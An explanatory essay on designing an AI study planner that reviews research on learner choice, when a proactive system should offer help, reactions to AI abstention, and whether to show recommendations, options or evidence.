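In *The Effect of Informing Agency in Self-Directed Online Learning Environments*, Xie, Nelson and colleagues (2020) had 79 novice programmers spend about a week using one of three versions of a Python course. In the first, learners chose freely from a map of topics. The second added estimates of their skill and recommendations about what to do next. In the third, learners also saw estimates and recommendations, but the system picked each new exercise, and they could only do that exercise, read the related lesson or review earlier material.

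The median learner completed 43 exercises in both versions with free choice and 29 in the version where the system chose. Test scores barely differed, with medians between 21.8 and 23.5 out of 39.5. Informed choice therefore went with more exercises than system control, but the extra information made no visible difference, since learners who chose without it did just as many. Seeing the whole course may have mattered more, because a list is easier to finish when you can see all of it. Learners without the map complained that they couldn't tell how much was left.

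Learners' written comments suggest why the extra work did not help. Some who scored well went straight to the exercises and returned to a lesson only when they got stuck. Some low scorers got lost among the topics, and one wished the next lesson "was just given". Confidence and a previous programming course predicted test scores, but the version of the course did not. However, with groups of 23 to 31 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between versions.

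Feeling in control does not guarantee learning. Qin and colleagues taught university students the same material through a human teacher, recorded videos with a separate chatbot, or an AI lecturer that students could interrupt with questions. Students with the AI lecturer felt more in control than the other two groups. According to the paper's text, they also scored 11 percentage points higher on the test than the video group. In the results table, however, the video group scored 11 points higher than the human teacher's class, and the AI group scored 13 points higher than that class. If the table is right, the AI group beat the video group by only about 2 points, so its greater sense of control came with almost no extra learning.

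### Should beginners get fewer choices?

Many designers would conclude that beginners should have few choices and gain more as they improve. One argument for this comes from the "expertise reversal effect" that Corbalan and colleagues describe, in which support that helps a beginner can get in an expert's way. For example, explanations printed on a diagram help a novice understand it, but someone who already understands the diagram has to read them to find out that they are unnecessary.

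That is a good reason to withdraw explanations as a learner improves, but it is much weaker evidence about how much choice to give them. A student who no longer needs worked examples in algebra may be no better at planning their revision. Another student may have planned their own revision well for two years and still be weak at algebra, and it would be a mistake to restrict that student's control over their timetable because of their algebra scores.

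The evidence also comes from comparing different people at one time. High achievers in the physics trials probably differed from low achievers in study habits as well as in physics achievement, and those habits may be why they benefited from freedom. Neither trial gave pupils a few choices and then added more, so it is unclear whether a low achiever who improved would start to benefit from freedom.

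*Artificial intelligence and learner autonomy* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 studies, suggests in its literature review that gradually withdrawing support affects whether learners take over the planning or the tool does it for them, but it did not test this. It also reports that AI greatly improves self-regulated learning overall (an effect size of 1.6), which is hard to reconcile with the declines in the physics trials. Its estimates for the cognitive and motivational parts of self-regulation, about 0.4 and 0.5, are much smaller and seem more believable.

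Learners also use the same choice in different ways. *Exploring shared control in upper primary school learners* describes four patterns in how 98 fifth-grade pupils set the difficulty of their maths tasks while the software selected the tasks. To judge whether a student chooses well, a designer would do better to look at the student's choices than at their grades.

### Learning to choose by choosing

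Critics of the gradual approach reply that people learn to choose only by choosing. A student who always picks from three sensible timetables never finds out what a bad one is like. The restriction may also never end, because a student who hasn't practiced planning will keep looking unready for it.

Some evidence supports the critics. The top third in the first physics trial reported less self-regulation when the system organised their review. Overriding a choice can also remove the benefit of a good method. In *Metacognitive Control and the Spacing Effect*, Son let adults and children choose whether to study word pairs in one block or spread out over time, then overruled a third of their choices. Spreading out study usually improves memory, and it did here when people had chosen it. Adults who had wanted to study in one block did not benefit when they were made to spread it out.

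Low achievers in the second physics trial had free choice, and their self-direction fell. This is weak counterevidence, because they asked for help so rarely that they got little practice at choosing, and the trial did not test how well they chose afterwards. It does show that offering people a choice is not enough to make them practise using it.

Atkinson's students did quite well with free choice and one piece of advice, to test themselves on words they didn't know. Such advice might prevent many poor choices without removing any options. It works best when learners can easily tell whether they are following it, as they can with vocabulary. Dividing a week between algebra and essays is harder, because the student may not find out for weeks whether the division was good. This delay is a reason to start with a short menu, let the student see how each choice turned out, and lengthen the menu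 soon.

### Narrowing the options in the study planner

In the first week, the planner could offer three timetables. One would keep the current hours, one would move an hour to algebra, and one would move two. The planner should also offer a blank timetable for a student who has a different idea, such as moving an hour from algebra to essays.

The planner can leave out options that would waste time, such as algebra topics the student has mastered, as the tutor did in the simulation. But it should not hide an option just because it ranks another option higher, so "more essay practice" should stay available even when the planner's estimate favours algebra. The student should still be able to open the full list of topics, since the mastery estimate may be wrong and an easy topic can be a good warm-up.

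Each option should state what the student will do. "Two hours of simultaneous equations, instead of Thursday's timed essay" is much easier to judge than "more algebra". The pupils who complained about shared control in the physics trial had no such descriptions of their options.

The planner should shorten the list of topics only in response to how the student chooses. If most of a fortnight's algebra practice has gone on mastered topics, the planner should first ask why the student is avoiding the harder ones. It can then point out the pattern and offer a shorter list, which the student may decline. In *Adaptive Practicing Design to Facilitate Self-Regulated Learning*, Yan, Lin and Kinshuk (2024) designed a practice system in which learners can skip a question because it is too easy or too hard. They tested the design only in a simulation and in interviews with experts, but the distinction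 is useful because a student who skips hard questions may need a lesson on the topic, whereas one who skips easy questions may be further on than the planner has estimated.

A student who never gets round to correcting mistakes could agree to have missed problems come back after two days and again after seven, as in the first physics trial. The student would decide once and could cancel at any time. This keeps the routine that seems to have helped low achievers without forcing it on students who already have a good one.

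From the third week, the student should draft the timetable before seeing the planner's suggestions. Waiting for proof that the student is ready could easily use up all six weeks, and a poor draft in week three still leaves time to recover. If algebra scores then stay flat while essay marks fall, the student can go back to the three options for a week and then try drafting again.

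## Deciding when the system should speak up

Suppose the student does badly on an algebra test on Tuesday evening. The planner could immediately propose moving two hours from essays to algebra, or it could wait in case the test was a fluke. Proposing changes too readily wastes the student's time, but waiting too long may lower their marks. Horvitz's paper on LookOut, the calendar assistant, gives a method for making this choice.

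### Comparing silence with a proposal

The method starts with a probability, *p*, that the user needs something, given what the system has observed. The designer lists the system's possible actions and assigns each one a value if the user has the need and another if they don't. For each action, the system multiplies the first value by *p* and the second by 1 − *p*, then adds the results to get the action's expected utility. It takes the action with the highest total.

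For the planner, the student "needs" the two-hour switch if it would improve their exam result. The values below are made up for illustration.

| Planner's action | Value if the student needs the change | Value if the student doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.2 | 1 |
| Propose the change | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Change the plan unasked | 1 | −1 |

Staying silent has some value even when the student needs a change the system could propose, because the student may notice the problem themselves. When no change is needed, a proposal is worse than silence because the student has to read it and may wrongly accept it.

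If *p* is 0.5, silence has an expected utility of 0.6 and a proposal has 0.75, so the planner should propose. To find the probability at which the better choice switches, write out both totals:

- Silence: 0.2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.8*p*
- Proposal: 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 + 0.1*p*

They are equal when 0.3 = 0.9*p*, so the threshold is 0.33. The same calculation works for any two actions:

threshold = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

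The loss is how much worse the bolder action is when the student doesn't need the change (here 1 − 0.7 = 0.3), and the gain is how much better it is when they do (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). Missing a useful change does twice as much harm as making an unnecessary proposal, so the planner should sometimes propose a change that is probably unnecessary.

The threshold also depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is worth less when the user is concentrating on something else. If the student is halfway through a timed essay, an unnecessary proposal might be worth 0.1 instead of 0.7, which would raise the threshold to 0.6. A user in a hurry may lose more from the system's silence, which would lower the threshold.

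### Taking away the option to act alone

Changing the plan unasked has an expected utility of 2*p* − 1, which exceeds that of proposing the change once *p* passes 1.7 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.89. With these values, the planner would stay silent below 0.33, propose the switch between 0.33 and 0.89, and change the timetable without asking above 0.89. If a wrong unasked change were worth −10, perhaps because the student would miss a coursework deadline, the upper threshold would rise to about 0.98 and the lower one would stay the same.

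If the student has the final say over the timetable, the third row of the table no longer applies. The planner then proposes the switch whenever *p* is above 0.33, even when *p* is 0.99.

In this example, that restriction does little harm. When *p* is 0.95, an unasked change is worth 0.90 and a proposal is worth 0.795, so the student loses about 0.1. The loss is largest, at 0.2, when the need is certain, because the student might still refuse a good proposal or never open it. The loss would be much larger for a rescue robot whose operator can't answer in time.

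The restriction also protects the student from an overconfident planner. If the planner's confidence is 0.95 when it should be 0.80, an unasked change would be worth 0.60 and a proposal 0.78. A designer could get a similar result by giving unasked changes a lower value, on the grounds that the student loses practice in planning. Once a correct unasked change is worth no more than 0.8, the planner never acts without asking. But someone could later change that value, so it is safer to remove the planner's ability to make unasked changes.

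This assumes that the student considers each proposal. If they accept everything, a proposal has the same effect as an unasked change, and an unnecessary proposal is worth about −1. The planner should then make no proposals until *p* reaches about 0.71, the point at which an unasked change becomes better than silence. A student who never refuses therefore needs a planner that proposes less readily, even though their acceptances make the proposals look popular.

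### Where the numbers come from

LookOut got its probabilities from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another example of a scheduling email for continued training. Horvitz's team supplied default values for the outcomes, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

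A planner gets much less feedback than LookOut did. Users soon showed whether they wanted LookOut's calendar, but even after the exam nobody will know what the student would have scored with the old timetable. A mastery estimate can't be used in place of *p* either. Developers could compare earlier students who moved hours with similar students who didn't, though the two groups might differ in ways the records don't show.

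The planner's estimate of *p* will therefore be rough, but the planner should propose over a wide range of values, so it makes the same decision whether *p* is 0.5 or 0.8. Errors matter most near the threshold of 0.33. Better estimates may require closer observation of the student. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li and Eguchi, 2026) examines the tension between timely help and the limits learners set on what a tutor may observe.

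A modern version of the method uses two probabilities. In PRISM, a system designed by Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, an AI agent estimates how likely the user is to need help and how likely they are to accept it. It intervenes only if the chance of acceptance is at least

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + chance of need × cost of missed help)

Suppose the penalty is 0.3 for an unwanted interruption and 0.6 for failing to offer needed help. An agent that is certain the user needs help should then speak when the chance of acceptance is at least 33%. If the chance that the user needs help is only 50%, the threshold rises to 50%.

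This rule suits an assistant whose users know what they want, but it could fail a learner. Suppose the planner estimates a 90% chance that a student needs more algebra but only a 25% chance that they will agree, because they hate algebra. The rule would keep the planner silent, and the student would not hear the case for algebra because they were expected to dislike it. A planner could reasonably use the chance of acceptance to pick a better moment, but not to drop the subject.

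Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 recorded sequences of coding, writing and everyday activity. Three language models voted on when the person needed help and would have accepted it, and the results matched the consensus of human volunteers in 89% of a sample. When the researchers prompted two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to offer help without PRISM, more than half of the interventions were false alarms, compared with 23% with PRISM.

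Fu and colleagues also trained the model on selected examples, so the formula alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate test of thresholds, they used estimates of need that were not calibrated. (Estimates are calibrated if, for example, the need turns out to be real in about 70% of cases rated at 0.7.) A fixed cut-off of 0.5 caught 92% of the occasions for help, with 28% false alarms. The threshold that varied with need caught 72%, with 32% false alarms. Developers who don't trust their probabilities may do better with a fixed cut-off.

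The values are partly a matter of taste. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a benchmark for AI in group chats, uses timing judgements from the chat participants and treats their lasting disagreements as meaningful variation. A planner could ask the student how many unnecessary proposals they would accept to get one useful one. An answer of two sets the threshold at one third, and an answer of one sets it at a half. Most students would find this question easier than assigning a number to an unwanted proposal.

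### Picking the moment

Once the planner has a proposal worth making, it still has to choose when to show it. Horvitz's team timed how long people read an email before opening the calendar. People generally spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly.

Developers also seem more receptive to interventions at natural breaks in their work. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* reports a five-day study of 15 software developers in which an AI assistant made 229 unasked interventions. Developers engaged with 52% of those that came at a break, such as just after they had saved a finished piece of work to the project, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task. Timing may not explain the whole gap, because the triggers for the interventions also differed. One of the mid-task triggers was the developer declining an edit.

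*Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes a game helper that commented after every move. Four of its ten players complained about the interruptions, though they rarely objected to the advice itself. One said the AI "was telling me the answer before I asked it".

The planner can avoid most of this by holding its proposal until the student finishes a session or sits down to plan the week. It can also make an ill-timed proposal less disruptive by where it puts it. WebSeek, a tool for collecting and comparing data from websites, puts small suggestions where the user is working and larger ones in a side panel (Huang and Narechania, 2026, *Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web*). A change to the timetable belongs at the side, where the student can leave it until they finish an equation.

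### Experiments with unasked help

In *Should AI Ask First?* (Otmani, Bodonhelyi and colleagues, 2026), 81 people learned about Bayes' theorem from a 14-minute video. One group had an AI mentor that only answered requests. The other had a mentor that also offered short prompts at natural breaks and waited a while after each exchange before offering another prompt. Learners with the proactive mentor exchanged an average of 10.5 messages, compared with 2.9 in the other group, and 8% of them never used the mentor, compared with 32%. According to TUM's summary of the study (2026), these learners also attempted more answers and accepted more help.

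Both groups learned, and the difference in their gains was not significant, though it favoured the group that had to ask. That group also felt they had more choice and control.

A tutor that interrupts less may avoid the loss of control. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 117 adults who worked on calculus problems on paper for 35 minutes. One group had an AI tutor that received only what they typed. In the other two groups, the tutor could see their handwriting through a phone camera, and in one of those two it could also speak first.

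This tutor waited unless it had good evidence. It could point out a clear, consequential error as soon as it saw one, but a pause alone was not enough for it to offer help. The same step had to stay unresolved over several views of the page. The tutor waited after 96% of its 5,047 checks. It sent 167 unsolicited messages, 157 of them about errors, and eight of the 40 people in its group received none.

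Scores on an unaided test rose from 3.3 to 4.6 out of nine across the whole study. After adjustment for starting scores, final scores were 4.7 with the typed-only tutor, 4.2 with the tutor that could see but had to wait, and 4.9 with the one that could speak first. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the study was too small to detect a gap much smaller than one point. Learners who started with low scores seemed to gain more from the proactive tutor, but Kotalwar and colleagues looked for that pattern only after seeing the data and treat it as a hypothesis.

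People who received unprompted messages mostly disagreed that these had interrupted their work, averaging 2.5 out of seven. Twelve people in the proactive group wanted the tutor to step in more, and 11 of them had already received some unprompted help. One wanted it to "only point out mistakes unprompted" and leave the next step alone. The three groups rated their control similarly, but the question was about choosing the next mathematical step. Otmani and colleagues' learners judged their control over the mentor itself, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

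People can also decide in advance when a system should give help they haven't asked for. Luo and colleagues gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles and a small budget that shrank with every second and with every move the AI made for them. A third had no help, a third could press a button for it, and a third set a timer before each puzzle for how long they could be idle before the AI stepped in. All three groups made similar progress. The timer group rated the AI more helpful than the button group did (5.0 versus 4.1 out of 7), but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for how much help people had used or how far they had got.

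The timer's help came after an average pause of 7.3 seconds, whereas people with the button asked after 4.7. Despite the longer wait, people with the timer liked it at least as much as the others liked the button, perhaps because they no longer had to keep deciding whether to ask. The AI was solving puzzles for people who were paying for each move, so the result is weak evidence about learning. But it supports letting students set a rule such as "tell me if my algebra scores fall two weeks running".

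Unasked help can also feel threatening. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) had 761 American workers imagine preparing a client presentation with help from ChatGPT or a colleague. Workers who imagined unasked help agreed more with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". For ChatGPT, the average threat score was 2.37 with requested help and 2.70 with unasked help, a small effect. The difference was much larger for a colleague, with averages of 1.83 and 2.83.

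A further study with 571 workers compared an AI that offered help and waited for an answer with one that produced a draft unasked. Threat scores were 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the unasked draft, against 2.47 for requested help. Asking permission made no detectable difference to how threatened people felt. This suggests that a "Would you like me to?" button won't make an unwanted message less threatening, but it doesn't weaken the case for leaving the timetable to the student. The workers were reading about an AI that intervened in their work uninvited. A student who signed up for a planner to get proposals may react better, though neither study tested that.

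Together, the experiments support unasked help more as a way to reach people who don't ask than as a way to raise scores. In Kotalwar and colleagues' proactive group, six people never wrote to the tutor, and five of them still received its corrections. Both experiments that measured learning lasted a single session, which may be too short for extra help to show up in test scores.

### When the adviser has nothing to offer

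A student who opens the planner every Sunday expects a proposal and will notice if there isn't one. A system abstains when it withholds advice it would normally give, for example because it is too uncertain. Most research has dealt with when a system should abstain, but how users react matters too.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. Each person chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then switch. The AI advised one group every time but showed the other "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people took it.

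Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance was 38% with constant advice and 53% with the adviser that sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, it was 73% with constant advice and 68% with abstention, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions was significant. It depended on how skilled people thought they were, and their actual accuracy made no difference.

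The self-rated experts who got constant advice seem to have tired of it. When their first answer was wrong, they took the AI's advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later, although the advice was always sound. Among those whose AI sometimes abstained, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. They also said the advice took less effort to deal with, but Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that this accounts for only about two percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the 15-point difference must have another cause. The AI abstained at random, although people had been told that it would advise when its input was useful. The experiment therefore shows how people react to occasional silence, but not whether well-chosen silence would work better.

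A student who feels lost in algebra probably resembles the less confident group, for whom getting no advice brought no relief. The planner should therefore explain why it has no suggestion on a Sunday. The student should respond differently to "Your current hours look fine" than to "I have only three algebra results, which is too few to judge", even if *p* is 0.3 in both cases. With so few results, one more test could change *p* a lot, so the planner could suggest a ten-minute test before it proposes changing the timetable.

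### How false alarms wear people out

Even a perfectly calibrated planner will produce many false alarms if its threshold is 0.33. When *p* is just above 0.33, about two in three proposals are unnecessary. The student can tolerate this for a while, but each false alarm gives them a reason to skip the next proposal, and they may skip one they need.

The basic calculation leaves this out because it treats every proposal as if it were the only one. A designer can correct for it by lowering the value of an unnecessary proposal to reflect the damage it does to later ones. If that value falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.5.

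The self-rated experts tired of sound advice, which suggests that accuracy alone won't solve the problem. Wolczynski and colleagues also cite research on clinical software in which large numbers of alerts made clinicians less likely to accept them, and a study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using the AI's findings because weighing them took too much effort. A planner should therefore limit how many proposals it makes as well as how many are wrong. If a student reviews their timetable weekly, one proposal a week is probably enough.

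The planner should also keep unopened proposals separate from refused ones, because a student who refuses has seen the suggestion and may have a good reason. If two proposals in a row go unopened, the planner should stop sending them and ask at the next planning session whether the student wants fewer proposals or a different time for them.

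## Choosing between evidence, options and a recommendation

Once the planner has decided when to raise algebra, it has to choose what to show the student. It could recommend moving two hours, offer a few timetables, or present the student's results and let them draw their own conclusion. Most decision-support software recommends one answer and explains it. Some researchers think this is the wrong approach for important decisions, and experiments on their alternative have had mixed results.

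### Bluster and Prudence

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you suggest, but never gives you an answer. When an audience of more than 100 people chose between them, only three preferred Bluster. Miller argues that nearly all decision-support software works like Bluster.

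Miller first objects that a recommendation gives people a second thing to judge. A doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis must work out both what is wrong with the patient and whether to trust the software. People are bad at the second task, so they ignore good advice or follow bad advice. An explanation helps less than it might, because it usually justifies the recommended answer. A doctor who suspects a different disease learns why the software rejected it, but not what evidence might support it. Miller also objects that the software, rather than the doctor, controls which possibilities get discussed.

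His alternative, Evaluative AI, can narrow the options but gives evidence for and against each one. In his mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions, the software highlights three of seven possible diagnoses and the doctor opens one. For basal cell carcinoma, the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a working version that finds such evidence in photographs. They measured how accurately it classified lesions, but not whether it helped anyone diagnose them.

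Miller bases the idea on research showing that experts tend to decide by starting with a hunch and then testing it. In one study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good argument for showing people evidence against their own ideas, but it applies less well to beginners, because a student who has never planned six weeks of revision may have no hunch worth testing.

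Miller recommends Evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work better when the stakes are low, time is short or there are many decisions. He also admits that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that Evaluative AI makes them do more work. Dividing up the study week fits his conditions fairly well, since it happens once a week and affects the exam, but choosing tomorrow's exercises does not.

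### Putting a number on evidence

To show evidence for and against something, a system needs to know which way each observation points and how strongly. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use a measure called weight of evidence, which goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1878 and which the statistician I. J. Good later popularised. It compares how likely an observation would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false:

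weight of evidence = log [P(observation if true) ÷ P(observation if false)]

The fraction inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 has a positive logarithm and supports the hypothesis. A ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm and counts against it. For example, if people with flu are twice as likely to have a fever as people without it, the ratio is 2, and finding a fever doubles the odds of flu. (Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false.)

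Logarithms are convenient because the weights add up:

log of the new odds = log of the old odds + weight of evidence

Take the hypothesis "the student has not mastered algebra", with invented figures. The student gets less than half marks on a test. Suppose 60% of students who have not mastered algebra do this badly, compared with 10% of those who have. The ratio is 6. The student then solves a hard homework problem without hints, which 20% of the first group and 50% of the second would manage. That ratio is 0.4. If the planner starts with even odds, the calculation in base-10 logarithms is:

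- Starting odds of 1: 0
- Bad test, ratio 6: +0.78
- Homework problem, ratio 0.4: −0.40
- Total: +0.38, or odds of 2.4 to 1

The probability that the student has not mastered algebra is therefore 2.4 ÷ 3.4, or about 0.71.

This assumes that the two observations are independent once we know whether the student has mastered algebra. Suppose the student had instead taken two tests on the same afternoon and done equally badly on both. Adding the weights would give odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of 97%. But if a headache spoiled both tests, the second adds almost no evidence. The full formula that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give accounts for this by calculating each new ratio given the earlier observations, which requires much more data.

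The starting odds also matter. If only one in five students at this stage has not mastered algebra, the same two observations raise the probability from 20% to about 38%. Although the observations are evidence of a problem, the student has probably mastered algebra. People often neglect starting odds, and some of the ten machine-learning practitioners whom Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed struggled with them. A planner could express the starting odds in words, such as "Most students at your stage have already mastered this."

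Whether to move the two hours depends partly on what the student values, so even a perfect estimate would not settle it. Miller acknowledges that Evaluative AI does not help people work out what they value.

### The same numbers on different screens

The planner could present these two observations in several ways:

| Form | What the student sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Move two hours a week from essays to algebra." |
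| Recommendation with explanation | "Move two hours a week from essays to algebra. There is a 71% chance that you haven't mastered algebra, mainly because of Tuesday's test." |
| Options | Three timetables that move no hours, one hour or two hours to algebra |
| Evidence | "Suggests you haven't mastered algebra: under half marks on Tuesday's test (strong). Suggests you have: a hard homework problem solved without hints (moderate)." |

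The 71% figure does not show that the observations disagree. Two weak observations that both pointed towards a problem, each with a ratio of about 1.55, would give the same figure. A student who sees one strong result on each side might sensibly want another short test before changing anything, but only the last screen would lead them to consider it.

The last screen also leaves the student to combine the results. A student who assumes they cancel out will put the chance at 50%, which is further from the right answer than the number is. So experiments are needed to find out whether people do better with evidence or with a recommendation.

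### Learning from an explanation without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina tested what people learn from AI advice in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). Participants saw pairs of meals and chose which contained more of a given nutrient (carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre). Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first measured what participants already knew, the second sometimes came with help from a simulated AI, and the third tested what they had learned.

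Each person also answered some questions without the AI, for comparison. With "minimal feedback" they found out after answering only whether they were right, and with "explanation feedback" they also saw the relevant fact. The AI's explanations contained the same facts but appeared before the final answer. The three experiments differed in what the AI showed:

| The AI's help | People | Improvement while helped (minimal feedback) | Learning: AI help | Learning: minimal feedback | Learning: explanation feedback |
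|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 (0.167) | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.391 (0.110) | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 (0.158) | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

The scores measure improvement since the first question, where 0 means no change and 1 means a rise to full marks. All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time. But neither a recommendation with an explanation nor making people choose first taught them more than minimal feedback did. An explanation alone taught them about as much as explanation feedback did. The difference between 0.342 and 0.138 was significant, and a replication supported it.

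Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who were given a recommendation had no need to think about the fact. Those without one had to work out which meal the fact pointed to. The failure of the second design is more surprising, because other research had found that choosing first makes people less likely to follow bad advice. Perhaps choosing first makes people think harder about what they already know without making them take in anything new.

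The simulated AI was never wrong, although participants had been told that it sometimes would be, so the experiments did not test what happens when an explanation is misleading. The median participant in the first experiment finished in six minutes, so the learning may not have lasted. The layout also differed between designs, with green arrows pointing to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer in the other designs. Each design had its own experiment, so no experiment directly compared an explanation alone with a recommendation and explanation.

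People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone, scoring 0.388 compared with 0.255 for the rest. Both scores are well above the overall score for minimal feedback, so the design seems to have helped both groups, but it may widen the gap between them. The paper gives the size of the replication as 270 in some places and 300 in others, and the numbers of participants by gender add up to 300.

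### When answers teach too

An AI can also help people learn while still giving them an answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), the system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, this improved later unaided decisions more than an ordinary explanation did, without making the assisted decisions less accurate. If a student wants to keep every essay hour because essays carry more marks, a planner could similarly confirm that they do, then explain why an hour of algebra might still gain more.

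Medical training provides stronger evidence that people can learn from being given answers. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading lung scans. In the first, some trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases in which an AI outlined each nodule, listed its features and estimated the probability of cancer. The others studied the same cases without the AI. When they later diagnosed 30 new cases unaided, those trained with the AI were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the others, a small but significant gain. In the second experiment, trainees who had AI help with the first 15 cases did better on the next 15, which they diagnosed without it.

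The difference between the two tasks may explain why answers helped the trainees but not the people judging meals. A fact about avocados is useful without a recommendation, and adding one lets people skip the fact. Someone learning to read scans has to connect an appearance with a diagnosis, which is difficult if nobody reveals the diagnosis. Dividing up a study week is more like reading scans, except that the planner doesn't have the right answer either. The student will learn most about planning by comparing what they expected from a timetable with how it turned out.

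How people use the help also matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for more AI help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Later skill was more closely related to how much reasoning people had done themselves than to how often they had asked for help. This is a correlation, and people who were already good at the puzzles may have needed less help.

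### Two experiments that disagree

Gajos and Mamykina showed people the explanation for an AI's answer but not the answer itself. Evaluative AI goes further by giving evidence on every option. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared these two approaches with an ordinary recommendation. In the study, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it, a second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

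| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

A Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities are from the truth, so lower is better. People who saw evidence on all options scored best and took no longer to use it. The second group did badly, partly because they couldn't tell which price the evidence was supposed to support. An explanation without an answer works only if people can see what it relates to, as they could with the meals.

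The benefit depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with a recommendation, evidence on all options reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and increased disagreement with right ones by about 7. If those rates held for a more accurate AI, the recommendation would lead to more correct choices once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price. People might treat a more accurate AI differently, but a test in which half the predictions are wrong clearly favours Evaluative AI.

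Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each person, from education to body weight. There were five groups:

| Group | Average Brier score | Average time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
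| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence on the screen | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The last group used Kornowicz's version of Evaluative AI, in which people could choose whether to see the evidence for and against. This group had the worst average score, but the differences among the five groups were not significant. Only 62.6% of its members opened all the evidence for all four individuals.

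The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the clash:

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements per person | 12 | 4 |
| Facts about each case | 6 | 20 |
| How often the AI was right | Half the time | 15 of the 20 individuals |
| Display of evidence | Charts, always visible | Charts and text, hidden behind buttons for one group |
| Pay | At least £4, plus £2 for nine correct answers | £3, plus up to £6 depending on accuracy |

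Kornowicz offered larger bonuses to simulate higher stakes, but many people still left evidence unopened. The bonus may have been too small, or people may have thought the evidence wouldn't help. The AI was also right more often than in the housing experiment, so there were fewer mistakes for the evidence to help people avoid.

The two experiments' results are closer than they look, however. Le and colleagues compared a prediction shown with evidence and evidence shown on every option. The nearest match in Kornowicz's experiment is between the fourth and second rows of the table of scores (0.201 and 0.185), where evidence without a recommendation also did better by a similar amount. With only four judgements per person, the scores varied so much that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The group with the worst score had to click to see the evidence, and the housing experiment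 had no such group. Together, the experiments weakly support replacing a recommendation and its evidence with evidence alone, but they don't support hiding the evidence behind a button.

Kornowicz's result for recommendations alone is harder to reconcile with Miller's argument. People who saw only the recommended number did at least as well as anyone else, and were as quick as people with no help. If the only goal is a good estimate in little time, that experiment gives no reason to show people evidence instead.

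### Same accuracy, different mistakes

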